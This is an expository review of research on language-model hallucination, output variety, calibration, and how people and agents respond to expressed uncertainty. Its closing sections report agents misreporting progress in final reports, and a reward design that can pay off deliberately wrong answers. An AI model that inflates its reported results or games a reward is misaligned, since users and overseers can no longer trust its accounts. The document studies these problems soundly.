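Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that a conflict between validity and variety can be unavoidable. In their setting, a language is an infinite set of valid strings, and any string outside it is a hallucination. The true language is one of a list of candidates. An algorithm sees random examples from it, all valid, and has to generate new strings. The researchers ask for two properties, each with a probability that approaches 1 as the examples accumulate:

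- **Consistency:** every string the generator can write is valid and new.
- **Breadth:** the generator can write every valid string it hasn't seen.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed earlier that consistency alone is always achievable. The new theorem shows that no next-token generator can achieve both properties if valid examples alone aren't enough to identify the true language among the candidates. This is true of most interesting lists of candidates.

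An invented example shows why. The strings are whole numbers, and either all of them are valid or all but one. If all are valid, a generator with breadth must eventually be able to produce every number it hasn't seen. But the examples it has seen by then could also have come from a set of valid numbers that lacks one of the unseen ones, and in that case the generator could produce an invalid number.

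A generator may need to exclude very few valid outputs to eventually stop making errors. Suppose it can output any unseen number except the smallest unseen one. If one number is invalid, it will eventually become the smallest unseen number, and the errors will stop. If all numbers are valid, the generator excludes only one valid number at a time.

The theorem assumes that a computer can check whether the generator could write a given string, which is true of next-token generators. Later work, including *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), extended the result beyond such generators. The theorem also assumes that training contains only valid examples, and this assumption matters more. If training also includes labeled invalid examples, both properties are achievable for any list of candidates. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training could serve the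 same purpose as these invalid examples.

The theorem has little bearing on practical models because it doesn't account for how likely each string is. A real model gives every token some probability, so it can in principle write any string, valid or not. The theorem doesn't distinguish a model that makes an error once in a billion strings from one that makes an error half the time. It also doesn't cover whether the valid strings make good stories.

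### Why long text goes astray

A more practical conflict appears in long text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the entropy per token of text a model generates with the model's average logarithmic penalty on human-written text. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal. Too much entropy makes text incoherent, and too little makes it repetitive.

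When base models with up to 72 billion parameters continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems, the entropy of their text rose as it grew longer. It ended up well above the penalty on human text, which stayed level or fell slightly. A model is trained to predict the next token of text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text. One odd word makes the context less familiar, which makes further odd words more likely.

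Larger models barely reduce this problem in ordinary prose. The researchers explain this with a simplified model in which the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, and the text derails once it includes a word that occurred only once in training. With m words of training data, the chance of writing such a word at each step is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

For stories, α is about 1.11, so the exponent is −0.10, and reducing miscalibration to a tenth would take 10 billion times as much data. For code, α is 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33, so the same reduction would take about a thousand times as much. Exponents measured by comparing models of different sizes were similar, at about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code in the newer model families, and about 0 and −0.2 in the older ones. The match rests on only three datasets.

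Developers keep long text coherent by lowering the temperature or cutting off unlikely tokens. When Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature, entropy fell, but the model also gave less probability to human-written text. They treat this as a loss of diversity. Instruction tuning had the same effect, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy.

They also prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their procedure adjusts each token's probability using the predicted entropy of the text that would follow it. A rare word therefore loses less probability if the text after it would remain stable. If the predictions are accurate, this calibrates the entropy without raising the penalty on human text. But the procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every possible token.

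### Why cutting off unlikely words costs variety

A cut-off would remove every unacceptable next token and keep every acceptable one if the model ranked all the acceptable tokens higher and the cut-off fell exactly between the two groups. The utility tax on factual answers similarly depends on how well the model separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues tested how well models rank candidate tokens by completing a text after each candidate and having a second model judge the result. In story writing, acceptable and unacceptable tokens were mixed together far down the list. Larger models ranked them only slightly better.

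In simpler tasks, a model can rank the tokens perfectly and its output can still lack variety. When Llama-3.1-8B had to name a random US state, a cut-off rule that used only the number of valid tokens at each step achieved full validity and full diversity. The standard cut-offs did worse because their thresholds are fixed, while the number of valid tokens changes from step to step.

Small losses also multiply over a long text. The researchers prove this for a simplified case in which temperature is the only control and each token is less likely by a fixed factor than the one ranked above it. As the required validity approaches 100%, the model keeps at most half of the possible variety at each point where several continuations are valid, so at most 0.1% is left after ten such points.

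### Do methods against hallucination reduce creativity?

*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (2024) treats hallucinations as possible raw material for creative ideas, which would suggest that suppressing them has a cost. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected the same, but the effect depended on the method. They tested three:

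- **Chain of verification:** the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft.
- **DoLa:** the program subtracts the predictions of an early layer from those of the last layer, which favors tokens that gain support in the later layers.
- **Retrieval:** the program adds relevant documents to the prompt.

They applied these to models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In programming, they measured the share of techniques in a solution that didn't appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. In stories, they measured how rarely the model repeated short sequences of words. The table shows the approximate range of changes relative to the same models without the method:

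| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of verification | −3% to +12.5% | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | −2.5% to +3%, mostly below zero | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | not tested |

None of the methods had much effect on whether programs were correct and met the constraints, or on the quality of the stories.

Most of these effects are small, and the measures are crude. The programming score gives credit for unusual techniques even in programs that don't work, and a story with varied wording can still have a stale plot. Banerjee and colleagues don't report how much each method reduced hallucination in these models, so the results don't show how much creativity changes for each error avoided. Still, the results count against a general rule that fewer hallucinations mean less creativity. Checking a draft may even help creativity by prompting the model to reconsider its first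 idea, although the researchers didn't test this explanation.

### Post-training narrows what models write

Post-training has a much larger effect. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of poems written by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, at each stage of its training. They scored variety by using numerical representations of the text to compare the poems' meanings. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after direct preference optimization (DPO). In tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, Mistral-7B was well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, so calibration and variety may change separately.

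Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the loss to people's preference for familiar text. They examined 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters considered the reply that was more probable under a base model more helpful. If α is the strength of this preference and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, then among equally good replies the ideal result of preference training is

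new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, which has the same effect as halving the temperature in the Lyon example.

Other causes also reduce variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 models from the Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks and found that the same training method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the training data. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, found that the markers that separate turns in a chat also narrow open-ended writing, even at high temperature. Neither a preference for familiar text nor a chat format makes a model more accurate, so much of this loss does not come from reducing errors.

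### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Prompting can recover some of the lost variety without retraining. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several responses at once, such as five jokes about coffee, each with a probability. In creative writing, this raised the variety score by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one response at a time. After DPO, the Tulu model's poems scored about 30% for variety with verbalized sampling and 10.8% without it.

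Much of the gain comes from asking for a list. Human raters scored the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, and the average was 1.83 for separate requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. Adding probabilities made more difference for poems, which averaged 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 respectively. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling generally did no better than asking for all the answers.

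Questions with many right answers, such as "Name a US state", show the trade-off most directly, because the answers are easy to check. These are averages over the models tested, with 100 answers to each question:

| Request | Share of right answers found | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 10% | 100% |
| List | 64% | 96% |
| List with probabilities | 67% | 96% |

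Increasing variety lowered accuracy by four points here, a small loss compared with finding more than six times as many of the right answers. In stories, the effect on quality depended on the model. With verbalized sampling, the quality score that another model gave GPT-4.1's stories fell from 59.7 to 54.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly changed (65.8 and 65.9).

The probabilities in such a list aren't confidences that an answer is true. California may warrant a higher probability than Vermont because people write about it more, but both are states. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that the test of these probabilities compared them with how often each answer appears in a large body of text. It also cites work in which the confidences models gave to several candidate answers often added up to more than 100%.

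### Training a model to give several answers

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* changes the training instead of the prompt. The model gives three different answers in one response, and the reward is the number of right ones. The table compares the version without stated confidences with three separate answers from an ordinary RLVR model:

| Task | Right answers per set | Accuracy of first answer |
|---|---|---|
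| Medical diagnosis | 0.62 → 0.79 | 50% → 42% |
| Questions with missing information | 0.17 → 0.27 | 19% → 19% |
| Programming | 0.98 → 1.35 | 29% → 49% |

In diagnosis, the model found more of the plausible conditions, but its first suggestion was right less often. The ordinary RLVR model's first suggestion was also right 42% of the time when the researchers asked it for three diagnoses, so the drop may come from giving several answers at once rather than from the new training. The gain in programming looks larger than it is, because the untrained model already reached 34% when asked for three programs.

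The method needs answers that a program can check, and stories have none. The researchers didn't test it on creative writing.

### Which tasks show a conflict?

The conflict is clearest in long prose, where current ways of keeping text coherent also make it less varied. It is small for questions with many right answers. For questions with a single right answer, variety has little value in the final reply, so users can choose a low temperature for facts and a higher one for fiction. Choosing a temperature doesn't help with writing that needs both accuracy and variety, such as a historical novel with accurate dates or a new scientific hypothesis.

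None of these experiments trained a model to abstain or to state its confidence accurately and then measured its creative writing. A good first test would use the methods that reward a stated confidence separately from the answer, because they put the least direct pressure on what the model writes. If the model's stories still became more alike after such training, it would probably be because stating confidence and writing stories rely on some of the same weights.

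## Do people and AI agents act on expressed uncertainty?

People usually trust an answer less when a model expresses doubt about it, but this doesn't always lead them to better decisions. It helps only if the model doubts the answers that are more likely to be wrong and people have a more reliable way to find the answer. Both conditions also apply to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as web search.

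### What readers think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. The 301 participants read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from token probabilities, which the participants didn't see.

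The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers given the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.60, not far above chance. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

Participants trusted answers that began "I am sure" most, followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them spot errors.

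To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those ratings, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. A warning that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who has no better answer. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

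### Percentages, labels and hedges

People interpret confidence percentages differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the response was right. Others took it to mean the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from its sources. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer. Most still preferred percentages to labels such as "high".

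Verbal hedges are vaguer than numbers, but people roughly agree on how to rank them. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned probabilities to 14 expressions, and on average the probabilities rose with the confidence of the wording. Individuals can still assign widely different probabilities to a phrase such as "very confident".

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each saw one chatbot response about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with a confidence label, a percentage, sources, sources plus a hedge, or nothing extra. These indicators slightly changed people's impressions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the response was right. This is unsurprising, because people who know whether a response is right no longer need its stated confidence to judge it. The experiment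 doesn't show how people would treat a percentage after months of seeing how accurate the chatbot's percentages were.

### Does expressed doubt improve decisions?

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, directly tested how expressed uncertainty affects decisions. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of them. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was first-person in one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal in the other ("It's not clear, but...").

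| AI answers | Agreed with the AI | Got the question right |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| None shown | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with no hedges. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge, so the case for "I'm not sure" over "It's not clear" is weaker than it looks in the table.

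The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. People in the first-person group were right almost as often when the AI's answer had no hedge (73.6%) as when it had one (75.7%). The hedges therefore seem to have made people warier of the whole system. This wariness helped because the system was wrong half the time, but it could reduce accuracy with a system that is nearly always right. People in this group were also less willing to use the system again.

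The people without AI answers did best, probably because they looked things up. They reported searching the internet themselves for 93% of questions, compared with 19% for people who saw AI answers without hedges.

More detailed displays of uncertainty can discourage checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty display, and the others saw a single score, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on each word. None of the displays improved participants' accuracy, which was 65.7% without them and 61.7% to 64.8% with them. Word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Scores for each step cut the share of questions on which people clicked a source link from 56% to 32%.

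These scores came from the model's token probabilities or its own statements, and the researchers didn't select them for quality. People may have gained nothing because the scores were uninformative. Each display also used a different method of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate the effects of detail and method.

Telling people how accurate an adviser is overall may help even if the adviser gives no confidence for each answer. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to detect lies in transcripts of a game show. They did worse with a poor AI adviser than they would have alone, unless they were told its true quality.

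### Training a model on its readers' forecasts

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) judged a model's wording by what readers conclude from it. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its readers' forecasts are calibrated.

They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages:

1. The model writes many paragraphs on the same topic. A second model merges them into one, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. Llama then learns to write paragraphs like the merged one.
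2. Llama writes a new paragraph, and a reader uses it to forecast the answer to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the right answer.

During training, the reader was another model, because paying people to read every paragraph would have cost too much. Suppose three diagnoses have true probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A paragraph that leads the reader to those probabilities scores −0.90 on average, while one that leads the reader to 90%, 5% and 5% scores −1.26.

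Damani and colleagues showed that adding the logarithmic score to a reward for correctness can reward deliberately wrong answers. This strategy fails when a paragraph scores well only if it leads the reader to put probability on the right answer, because giving a wrong answer and saying it is wrong doesn't do that.

Human readers made better-calibrated forecasts with this model than with a version trained only to be accurate, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions. The model also became better calibrated and more accurate when writing biographies, which it hadn't been trained on, although the accuracy gain came partly from making less precise claims. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the results don't show how people weigh a hedge against their own beliefs.

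*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a fixed table instead of a simulated reader. The table is based on a meta-analysis of the probabilities people attach to 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite", and is used to match hedges to the model's confidence. This method is simpler, but it is meant to make the model express its own uncertainty faithfully and doesn't reward it for helping readers forecast correctly.

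### When wrong advice replaces "I don't know"

Access to AI advice can make people stop admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

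In the first four experiments, participants in the AI groups could ask for advice. In the last, it appeared automatically. Some groups in the last three earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Each cell gives the result without AI first, then with it:

| Experiment | People | Paid for accuracy | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
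| 1a | 314 | No | 36% → 6% | |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% → 3% | |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

The advice replaced some blanks with wrong answers, but it also led to fewer correct answers, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Experiment 2 also measured confidence, and unpaid participants' average rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

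Payment made people ask for advice less often when they had the choice, and it improved the accuracy of those with access to AI in all three experiments. But it hardly brought back "I don't know" answers, although declining would have served people better. In experiment 2, the paid group with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about 1 cent for the paid group without it. Under these rules, answering earns money on average only when a person is more than 50% sure, and people with AI were so confident that answering must have seemed worthwhile.

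The advice was wrong and confidently stated, and no group received hedged advice, so the experiments don't show whether hedging would have preserved people's willingness to decline. They also don't show how people respond to an AI that is usually right, when following its advice would often be sensible. A follow-up experiment could keep the same wrong answers and add "I'm not sure, but" to some of them.

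### When should an agent search, ask or stop?

An agent can use its confidence to choose its next step. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and stopping without an answer scores 0. An agent with probability p of being right scores 4p − 3 on average if it answers at once. If searching first deducts 0.1 points and leads to a right answer 90% of the time, the agent scores 0.5 on average by searching. Answering at once is better only when p is above 87.5%.

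If the search turns up conflicting pages and leaves the agent 70% sure, answering would lose 0.2 points on average. If asking a person deducts 0.6 points but settles the question, the agent should ask, because it would still gain 0.4 points. If nobody is available, it should stop.

Calibration alone isn't enough to make these choices well. For example, an agent might have a 95% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 45% chance on the rest. If it can tell the two halves apart, it answers the first half at once and searches on the second, earning 0.65 points on average. If it reports 70% confidence every time, it is still calibrated, but it searches on every question and earns 0.5.

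Yona and colleagues argue that tools make awareness of uncertainty more important. An agent also needs this awareness to decide how much to trust a page that contradicts what it already believes. Yona and colleagues cite four studies from 2025 and 2026 as evidence that search agents lack it and systematically overuse their tools.

Some overuse may be sensible caution, however. In the example, an agent loses 0.3 points by searching needlessly at 95% confidence and 1.7 by not searching at 45%. An agent that can't tell the two cases apart should search in both. To tell whether an agent is cautious or misjudging what it knows, researchers would need to vary the penalty for searching and see whether the agent's behavior changes.

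Tests that score only the final answer can't show whether an agent acts on its uncertainty, because an agent that looks everything up may do well until a search fails. Yona and colleagues recommend penalizing agents for searching for facts they already know and for trusting sources that contradict those facts, even when the final answer is right. But an agent that searches only when it is unsure will still miss the errors it makes consistently.

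*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) also treats wasted effort as miscalibration, such as when a model spends a thousand tokens working out 2 + 3. On this view, deciding when to stop thinking is the same kind of problem as deciding when to stop searching.

### Overclaiming in long tasks

Small errors in confidence add up over a long task. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each of 20 independent steps right and can't correct mistakes, it completes the task 67% of the time. If it believes the chance is 99.5% per step, it will expect to succeed 90% of the time.

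Users often judge an agent's work on a long task by its final report, which can overstate what the agent achieved. For example, an agent trying to make a program ten times as fast might make it only twice as fast and report that it has nearly reached the goal.

The agent may have overstated its result because it misjudged how good it was, or it may have judged the result correctly and described it too favorably. Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking the agent, before it writes its report, how likely it is that the program is at least nine times as fast. If the agent gave a low probability and still exaggerated in its report, better calibration wouldn't fix the problem.
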